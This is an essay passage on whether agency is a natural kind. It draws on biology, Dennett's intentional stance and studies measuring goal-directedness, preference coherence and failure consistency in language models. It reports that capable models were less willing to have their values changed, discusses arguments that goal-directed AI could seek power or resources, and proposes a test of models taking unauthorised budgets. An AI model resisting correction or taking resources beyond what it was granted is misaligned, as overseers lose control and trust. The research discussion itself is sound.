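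DiFrisco and Gawne concede that the concept of agency supports some very basic predictions. For example, an organism will tend to avoid things that damage it, and an ordinary object won't. They think such predictions are useful only to people who know nothing about how the organism works, and that biologists are no longer in that position. This seems right for *E. coli*. But crude predictions are more useful to people who meet a new AI system, because they often know little or nothing about how it works. Even its developers may be unable to explain most of what goes on inside it.

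In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that the critics had made a category error. He regards agency as something to be explained, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not as a rival to explanations by mechanisms or selection. People still use the concept of photosynthesis even though chemists can describe each step in terms of molecules. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but understanding how an eye works still requires optics.

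Ball's main example is a hare running from a fox. Hares flee because their ancestors that fled survived, but we can't predict from this whether a particular hare will turn left, turn right or hide. That depends on the ground, how tired the hare is, how close the fox is and the hare's past experience. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between their goals.

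He is right that many people who talk about agency in biology don't hold the view that DiFrisco and Gawne attack. The cluster view is certainly different, since it requires mechanisms that hold the properties together. But his example does little to defend the concept's predictive value, because we can't predict which way the hare will turn from knowing that it is an agent either. A better reply would have been a case where biologists recognised something as an agent, inferred another property from this, and then found it.

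In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Ball admits that no proper theory of agency exists yet. Okasha comments in the article that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. If it is only a synonym, inferring plasticity from agency is as trivial as inferring that a bachelor is unmarried. Ball also suggests that organisms that seem to show more agency have molecular pathways that are more open to influence from their surroundings. The cluster view predicts this kind of correlation. Henry Potter thinks the next step is to find ways of measuring different dimensions of agency, and such measurements would let researchers test whether the correlation holds.

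In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer a less ambitious defence. They think explanations in terms of goals are useful because they are short and suggest hypotheses. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough, and it suggests what to look for next. Such explanations can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees exist to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and so failed to see that the workers collectively control her.

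Bourrat and Barron also warn that these explanations may fail outside the conditions in which people devised them. We can treat a heart as having a goal when it is inside an animal, but not when it is in a dish. This is a serious problem for applying what biologists know about organisms to AI systems, which operate in very different conditions.

### Do models try equally hard at everything?

AI researchers have some advantages over biologists here. They can run the same system thousands of times and give it a new goal by typing a sentence.

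Several earlier measures of goal-directedness in AI, including one by Xu and Rivera in 2024, depended on how well a system achieves a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that this mixes up effort with ability. A weak chess player who thinks hard about every move may be trying harder than a grandmaster who is playing while watching television. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal someone has given it, and measure it by

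GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. As an invented example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices average 15 centimetres, the model averages 17, and it could have averaged 17.5 by fully using its skill at measuring blocks. Its goal-directedness is then 2/2.5, or 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

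To estimate R*, they tested each model on the separate parts of a task, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. The four main tasks all involved three to five simulated blocks.

- In the first, the model had to find the two tallest blocks with an inaccurate measuring tool, which it could use as often as it liked, and stack them.
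- In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- In the third, it also had to build these towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.
- The fourth combined everything, including the measuring.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every combination of task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

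The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the most important result for agency. So if one model scores higher than another at measuring and stacking, it will probably also score higher at planning and building. Two further tests gave similar orders, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. One tested whether a model would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell, and the other counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

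This is evidence of projectibility. The falling tower is the most interesting part because the formula for GD partly predicts persistence after a setback, even though such persistence doesn't enter into the formula. However, eight models from three companies is a small sample, and the tasks all involve stacking blocks and share many of their parts. Everitt and colleagues want measurements on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before anyone treats goal-directedness as a robust property with predictive power. They also compared existing models without disabling anything in them, so their results don't show why a model that tries hard at one task tries hard at another.

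### Parrots and property rights

Stable preferences are another candidate for the cluster. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as having no preference.

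They then looked for cycles, like the one between tea, coffee and water. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

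P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The function predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of weaker ones.

Consistent answers would matter little if they were unconnected to anything else a model did, so the researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested whether models value some situations as a means to others, by describing two starting points that lead to a good or bad end with different probabilities. The larger models' preferences between starting points fitted the ends they were likely to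 lead to.

In these tests, knowing that a model has consistent preferences helps predict its answers to a new kind of question. But saving a painting in a written answer takes no effort, and the experiments didn't test whether a model would work for an hour to get the outcome it had ranked first. The results also don't show why the properties go together. Larger models do better at almost everything, so size alone might make their preferences more consistent and their choices more likely to match those preferences. The models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

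### How consistent are a model's mistakes?

An agent with a steady goal of its own should fail in the same way each time. A satnav with the wrong address takes you to the same wrong house on every trip, while a lost driver ends up somewhere different on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently.

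They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ when it repeats a task. Their measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repaired software, generally attempting each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance.

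The pattern also appeared within single questions, so it can't be due only to hard questions taking longer. When the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, both halves were about equally accurate, but the mistakes in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

Model size had a mixed effect. The larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than the smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent mistakes on the hardest questions, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they were learning the right goal sooner than they were learning to pursue it consistently.

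This measure is easy to misread because, as Hägele and colleagues stress, a model can have a lower error and a higher incoherence than another. To use invented numbers, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, so its incoherence is 40 per cent. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, so its incoherence is 75 per cent, although both its squared bias and its variance are lower.

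Random mistakes can also cancel out. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt this would help much with actions in the world, which usually can't be undone and retried. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes might still do better.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models don't reliably make more coherent mistakes. Both findings may be right, because the first concerns quick choices between two sentences and the second concerns tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. If so, consistent preferences are a poor guide to whether a system will pursue a goal consistently over a long time. That would count against agency being a tight cluster, since these are two properties one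 would most expect an agent to have together.

All three sets of measurements come from models of 2025 or earlier. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so the numbers may be badly out of date, even if the methods aren't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests, in which researchers alter the environment or give the agent several goals at once, with probes of the model's internal representations. These probes could be useful for the cluster view, because two systems that behave alike may differ internally and might then respond differently in an untested setting.

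### From pursuing goals to seeking power

The most ambitious prediction people make from agency is that a sufficiently goal-directed AI system will try to acquire power or resources. Suppose someone gives a system a month to find a better material for batteries. More computers would let it examine more materials, so if its only goal is to find one, it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stay in operation until the task is finished. The same reasoning would apply to a system looking for a new antibiotic, so many researchers expect this behaviour from systems with very different goals.

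Everitt and colleagues accept a version of this. They call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI system to pursue a long-term goal by unsafe or unethical means, and give acquiring resources and seeking power as examples. But the absence of a prerequisite is usually a better basis for prediction than its presence. Taxi drivers need a driving licence, but most people with a licence don't drive taxis. Similarly, a system that lacks goal-directedness is unlikely to seek power in this way, but we need to know more about a system that has it to predict whether it will.

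A system can be expected to take extra resources only if they would help with its goal. A second data centre wouldn't help it book a flight. The system also has to be able to get the resources, and the benefit has to outweigh the effort and the risk of being caught. Finally, it must not care much about anything that weighs against taking them, such as staying within its instructions. An employee who is very determined to finish a project may still not steal from the company to pay for it.

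Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system and compared the ratings with models' utilities. They found that most models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which was no stronger in more capable models. The more capable models generally disliked coercive power. They were also less willing to have their values changed later.

The taste for power didn't grow as preferences became more coherent, which is some evidence that coherent preferences don't naturally lead to it. However, the argument about batteries predicts that a system will seek power as a means when a task makes power useful, and a system could do that while ranking power low on a list of outcomes. Similarly, many people who dislike asking for money do it when they have a charity to run.

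Hägele and colleagues argue against the prediction more directly. Taking power would require a long series of actions serving one purpose, and in their experiments mistakes were less consistent in longer series of actions. They also argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal, so developers shouldn't expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort. They therefore expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents, and think these systems are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

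This is a good reason not to assume that every capable system is a determined one. But developers are making the considerable effort because customers want systems that finish long tasks. And the measure compares different attempts at the same task, so it doesn't show whether the actions within one attempt fit together. A burglar who picks a different house at random every night is inconsistent from one night to the next, but may still carry out each burglary competently. An AI system could form a different harmful plan on each run and carry out any of them well.

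The researchers also believe that the goals in their tasks were close to what developers had trained the models to do. They expect that if developers mistakenly train a system towards the wrong goal, that mistake will make up a growing share of the error as systems improve and the other errors shrink. So their results give little reason to feel safe about a system whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

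Researchers could test whether agency predicts power-seeking. They could choose systems with similar abilities but different scores for goal-directedness, and give them jobs in a simulated company where they could easily take a larger budget or wider permissions than anyone had granted. The extra resources would help in only half the jobs. If the more goal-directed systems took more, and did so mainly when it helped, that would strongly support the inference from agency to power-seeking. If they took no more than the others, or took just as much when it didn't help, researchers would have to look elsewhere for the cause of power-seeking, perhaps in what the systems had learned to imitate.

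## Is goal-directedness only in the eye of the observer?

The researchers who measured goal-directedness in AI systems had to decide what to treat as a goal, what to record and what to compare the results with, and others could have decided differently. If every different decision led to a different verdict, the measurements would reflect the researchers' methods more than the systems, and there would be no cluster of properties for any cause to keep together.

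People who think agency depends on the observer often cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but his view is more realist than that suggests.

### Alarm clocks and lecterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We need physics to predict what will happen to an alarm clock in liquid helium, but we can predict when it will ring tomorrow by looking at the dial and assuming that the clock works as its maker intended. The third way, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs.

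The intentional stance works for people, most animals and chess computers. It even works a little for lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as looking for the best way to the ground. Dennett therefore needed a reason not to apply it to everything. For example, one could treat the lectern he was standing at as believing that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to match.

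When applied to people, the stance lets us predict things we otherwise couldn't. Suppose we overhear a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, because he is bringing his boss to dinner. We can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Martians who knew the position of every particle could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

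The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that such Martians would not need to regard us as having beliefs. Dennett replied that Martians who only tracked the particles would miss a pattern that is really there. A stockbroker ordering 500 shares, for example, could dial with a different finger or use different words, and the market would react in the same way. Dennett thinks that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective".

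### Stripes and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every element. His examples are grids of 900 black and white dots, each made by drawing five black bars on a white background and then changing some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only twenty dots differ from the bars, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take around 200 bits and the bars only a few more. If half the dots differ, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter than listing every dot, and the pattern is no longer there.

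On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". So observers don't create patterns by noticing them. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells to work as a computer that plays chess. Applying the rule to every cell would predict the next state perfectly, but it would take an enormous amount of work. Someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict its move in a few minutes by looking for a good one, though the prediction might be wrong because the program might play badly.

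This is a claim about causes as well as convenience. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd less than changing what they mean to passers-by. Dennett concludes that someone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which they can test by changing things and seeing what happens.

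Dennett still isn't as much of a realist as Boyd. He describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but not all, so one may expect her to order steak when the other expects lobster. Each loses some bets but makes money overall. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival descriptions to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown make different predictions, and switching temperature scales never changes a prediction.

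Someone who thinks agency is a homeostatic property cluster kind can look for further evidence where Dennett stops looking. If the processes in Ella's brain when she chooses are organised much as Brown describes, that is a reason to prefer Brown's account, even if Jones has won as many bets. Dennett would say, correctly, that looking at the brain means giving up the intentional stance, but anyone who wants to know whether a cluster has causes has to give it up at some point.

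Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that also goes further towards realism. It measures how long a computer program would have to be to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. For example, one could interpret the vibrations of a rock as a game of chess by writing a dictionary that paired each vibration with a board position. But the dictionary would be enormous, and the pattern of the game would come from the dictionary rather than the rock.

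### A mouse at a fork

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and it can smell which. We suppose that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. We don't want to assume that it always succeeds, so we use a whole family of predictions, one for each value of a number β that represents how reliably the mouse picks the better option:

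P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

If β is 0, the formula predicts a coin toss, and if β is very large, it predicts that the mouse will turn towards the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues use this formula because it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. They then choose the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual turns, minus the same figure for a coin toss.

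A mouse that turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time is best predicted by a β of about 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.9. Its score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores about 0.69 nats, or one bit. A mouse that turns at random scores 0, because assuming it has a goal predicts its turns no better than a coin toss.

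The score measures evidence. If the first mouse turns towards the cheese at nine of ten forks, its total is about 3.7 nats. This means its ten turns are about 40 times as probable if it seeks cheese and succeeds nine times in ten as they are if it chooses each turn by tossing a coin.

A mouse that turns *away* from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. This seems right, since a mouse that avoids cheese so reliably isn't doing it by accident, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that its score could be given a minus sign. Anything that can't affect the outcome scores 0, so by this measure a rock is not goal-directed towards cheese.

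The result depends heavily on the choice of outcome. For example, one mouse might always follow the cheese, while another always turns left, whatever it smells.

| | Goal: to get the cheese | Goal: to end up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mouse that always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if a system's own actions count as its goal, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that Dennett's lectern seemed to have desires. They therefore think it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They also acknowledge that a system's score may be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure the outcome the system is directed towards.

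### What if there is no cheese?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

They first remove the cheese. A hungry mouse searching the empty maze for cheese and a mouse wandering aimlessly now both score 0, because neither can affect whether it gets any. Similarly, if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, nothing it does can show whether it wanted to go there.

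These cases show that the measure sometimes lacks evidence. A sleeping dog also gives us no evidence about whether it likes sausages, but we don't conclude that its liking for them is in the eye of the beholder. We can wake it up and offer it one, just as an experimenter can put the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems, and they accept that measuring a system's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could solve some of them.

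A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or only to have it? A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour, and she might play the same shots in either case. Any goal can be made more specific in endless ways, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which version a system has.

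Observers can sometimes answer such questions from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that had to reach a goal region on a small grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers made the region larger, the agents' scores for goal-directedness towards it fell, because reaching it was easier and so weaker evidence of trying. The scores stayed higher when the researchers let the method search for whichever goal fitted best. The agents went to the nearest squares in the region, and the method had found a narrower goal that predicted this behaviour better than the official one.

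An observer can also tell two possible goals apart by creating a situation where they conflict. If the tennis player is ahead after fifty-five minutes and starts taking wild risks to finish the match, she probably cares about finishing within the hour. Some differences between goals will never show up in any situation, such as whether a mouse wants cheese or wants cheese that isn't on Jupiter. Such differences don't matter for predicting what the mouse will do.

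Their third problem is that agents interact. Suppose two mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To work out what the first mouse should do, we need to know what it thinks about the second, which depends on what the second thinks about the first. We can calculate this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The usual measures avoid this by assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent being studied, which is often false in real settings.

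This is a strong objection to using the simple measure on, say, a group of negotiating AI systems, but a weaker one to the existence of goals. Nobody can calculate whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, but the answer doesn't depend on who is looking at the board. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves suggest that a failure to measure something may only mean that the model is inadequate.

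They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded inside a system, since very different arrangements can achieve the same thing. But sorting points into two groups hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and one could presumably tell the two sets of networks apart by watching how they sorted. The experiment shows that some internal differences are hard to read, but this is far from enough to show that goals aren't encoded internally.

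They conclude that a score for goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This may be true, but relations can be objective. For example, whether a key fits a lock depends on the shapes of both, not on anyone's opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to be open about their assumptions, not to abandon the measures. They would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, without assuming that the systems have goals. But persistence is one of the two marks by which Nagel recognised goal-directedness. If researchers can observe it in a simulation, they can observe a good part of what the cluster view describes.

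### Four kinds of dependence

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that each of their four conditions for agency depends on a prior choice. They call these choices together a reference frame. One choice is which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, a traffic light that turns green when a car arrives is adaptive if any response to the surroundings counts, but not if adaptation requires a change in the rule the light follows.

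Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That doesn't follow from there being several possible choices, and it fits badly with their suggestion that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. They claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, but on the source of a system's actions they claim only that, in some cases, choosing between two plausible sets of variables changes the answer. Someone who believes in a cluster with vague boundaries would expect such cases. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

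The word "frame" suggests a comparison with physics. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour inside a train travelling at 100, her velocity is 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. She has no velocity independent of a frame. We can choose which frame to use, but her velocity relative to that frame is a matter of fact, not opinion.

"Depends on the observer" can mean several different things, and an HPC kind can survive some of them.

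**Dependence on a choice of variables.** This kind of dependence is the most like velocity's. The mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 or 0, depending on whether we record where it ends up or whether it gets the cheese. Once we choose, the score isn't up to us, and anyone with a full record of the mouse's turns and the cheese's positions can calculate both scores. The cluster view is compatible with this as long as its supporters specify the variables. "Systems that plan tend to persist" would then be short for a claim about planning and persistence as measured with those variables.

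But the comparison with velocity is imperfect. If we know the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour, we can convert any velocity inside it into a velocity relative to the ground. Predictions about whether the passenger will walk into the door are also the same in every frame. No one has a rule for converting a system's agency in one frame into its agency in another, and frames that lead to different predictions about what a system will do are more like Jones and Brown than like the carriage and the ground.

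**Dependence on a class of models.** Two researchers who record the same things may consider different explanations. Suppose a cat is beside the cheese one time in ten, and the mouse then turns the other way. If we consider only the goal of getting cheese, the mouse seems to make random mistakes and scores 0.37. If we also consider goals that involve cats, we can predict every turn, and the mouse scores 0.69.

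The second score is better because it comes from a better explanation. But we can't just prefer the richest class of models, since a rich enough class will contain some goal that fits anything, including the lectern. The usual remedy is to fit the models to some of the data and test them on the rest. A goal invented to match fifty past turns will probably fail on the next fifty, unless the mouse really behaves that way. So the cluster view can accept this kind of dependence too, provided the models have to predict data they weren't fitted to.

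**Dependence on a field's aims.** Sailors may group dolphins with fish, while most biologists have no use for a word that covers both dolphins and guppies. The forum post *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* argues that the sailors needn't be wrong. Dolphins and fish share some features because they live in water, so a sailor who hears that an unfamiliar animal belongs to this group can predict something about its shape. A category has to capture some statistical structure in the world, but there can be more than one such structure.

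Boyd included this kind of dependence in his theory from the start, since he thought that kinds are natural only relative to a field's inferences. Craver similarly argues that convention helps determine which mechanisms count as the same. But an aim can't make a category useful. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that could be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost. It has an exact location, but no field is likely to learn anything from it, even if its members want to.

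**Dependence on an observer's say-so.** A committee can make someone an honorary member of a club just by declaring it, whatever else is true of the person. If agency worked this way, an engineer could make a thermostat an agent by calling it one. Learning that the thermostat was an agent would then tell us only what the engineer had called it.

Agency could not be an HPC kind if goal-directedness depended only on the observer, because the category would no longer support predictions about its members. But none of the sceptical arguments establishes that it does. Rajcic and Søgaard show that measurements of goals depend on variables and models, and Abel and colleagues show much the same about boundaries, causes and adaptation. To conclude that goal-directedness depends only on the observer, they would also have to show that no choice of frame is better than another, and neither paper does.

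### When the frames disagree

The realist reply is weakest where it relies on different frames giving similar results. We accept velocity as objective partly because its values in different frames are systematically related. Suppose we examined fifty systems in twenty reasonable frames, and planning went with persistence in seven frames, with giving up easily in another seven, and with neither in the rest. Each result might be objective, in the sense that anyone using the same frame would get it. But planning and persistence would have no general tendency to occur together, so there would be nothing for a homeostatic mechanism to explain.

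Disagreement between frames about borderline cases would not threaten the view that agency is a kind. If a thermostat counted as an agent in half the frames and a dog in nearly all of them, that would be roughly what we expect of a vague kind. It would be far worse if some frames counted dogs but not rocks as agents, and others counted rocks but not dogs.

The properties might also cluster strongly in some frames and not at all in others. Agency would then be a natural kind only relative to some ways of measuring it, and defenders of the view would have to say which ones. This may be the most likely outcome, and it would make whether agency is a natural kind a much less interesting question than which measurements to use.

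The answer depends on which frames are reasonable. If we dismissed a frame because the properties didn't cluster in it, we would be certain to find a cluster in every remaining frame. We would have to choose the frames beforehand and for some other reason. For instance, researchers could keep the frames that best predict how much electricity a system will use or when it will break down, and only then check whether planning goes with persistence.

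### Why so many crabs?

People mostly agree about what is an agent, which is some informal evidence that reasonable frames don't lead to wildly different judgments. John Wentworth's *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* is about how to explain this agreement.

The title refers to how several groups of crustaceans have evolved into crabs. A biologist who thought that all crabs had one crab-like ancestor would be surprised by the deep differences between them. Learning that crabs have separate lineages would explain the differences, but the similarities would then be surprising.

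Wentworth thinks that agency is similar. He accepts the intentional stance, and agrees that an agent is something in our model of the world. This explains why two people may disagree about whether someone is following a plan or just a habit. But it doesn't explain why people agree that humans are agents and rocks aren't, or why they often agree about what evidence would count in a doubtful case. His usual explanation for such agreement is that the world has some structure that people with many different goals find useful to recognise.

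He makes the same argument about probability. Someone could consistently believe that the more often the sun has risen, the less likely it is to rise tomorrow. This person would be wrong every morning and would take each failure as a reason for more confidence. Logic doesn't rule out this view, but hardly anyone holds it.

One commenter thought Wentworth had conceded too much by calling agency subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, and there turned out to be a fact of the matter. The commenter suspects that "agency" will break up into several factors, with borderline cases lacking one or two of them, which is very close to the cluster view.

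However, agreement can have other causes. English speakers agree that the word for a dog is "dog" only because they learned it from each other. People also agree about where they see faces in clouds and electrical sockets because their brains are similar, even though no faces are there. Since people also tend to see intentions in events that involve no agents, some of our agreement about agents may come from this similarity too.

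According to Scientific American's *Crab Memes Amplify Mistaken Ideas about Evolution*, king crabs and true crabs are separated by nearly 300 million years of evolution, but every lineage that became crab-like was already a crustacean, and their ancestors may have looked something like lobsters. Their similarity is therefore due partly to similar circumstances and partly to what they started with. Two people who agree about which things are agents also start out alike, so agreement between less similar observers would be better evidence that agents are a structure in the world. A fox, for instance, seems to anticipate a hare's next turn but not a falling branch's, which is slight evidence that the distinction between agents and other things isn't peculiar to humans.

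Wentworth also warns that convergence is an empirical matter and may not occur. He thinks it probably doesn't for "consciousness", which people use to mean very different things. He advises anyone checking for convergence to ask people for examples instead of definitions, because people are bad at defining the words they use. This is good advice for agency, since philosophers' definitions of it differ far more than their judgments about whether dogs or rocks are agents.

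### White cheese

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 forum post by jbkjr, defends the view that to be an agent is to be reliably predictable by the intentional stance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that even if all observers agreed on what a system was trying to do, and their predictions had always been correct, they might be wrong about what it would do next.

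Shah agrees that this explains the human concept of agency. But the argument that AI might cause a catastrophe is about what a system would do in circumstances no one has yet observed. People often say that it would act dangerously *because* it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "it is an agent" means only that treating it as one has predicted its behaviour so far, this doesn't explain why it would act dangerously. None of the behaviour so far included a catastrophe, so we still need a reason to think the description will hold in a situation where it predicts one.

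For example, suppose that all the cheese the mouse has ever met was yellow, and that nothing else in its maze was. If it always turned towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 both for seeking cheese and for seeking yellow things. But the two descriptions predict opposite turns if we put white cheese on the left and yellow soap on the right. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate such goals, and suggest that one might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing the mouse's circumstances.

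jbkjr replied that we can require a description to work in new situations and not only in old ones. To find such a description, we would have to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which means making further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed, and had already listed some of the things that could help, including details of a system's mechanism and of what its training tends to produce.

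The cluster view has an advantage over the intentional stance alone because it requires causes as well as a record of successful predictions. If we learn that the mouse finds cheese by smell, we can expect it to choose the white cheese over the soap, and to get lost when it has a cold. We would not have guessed the effect of the cold from knowing only that the mouse wants cheese.
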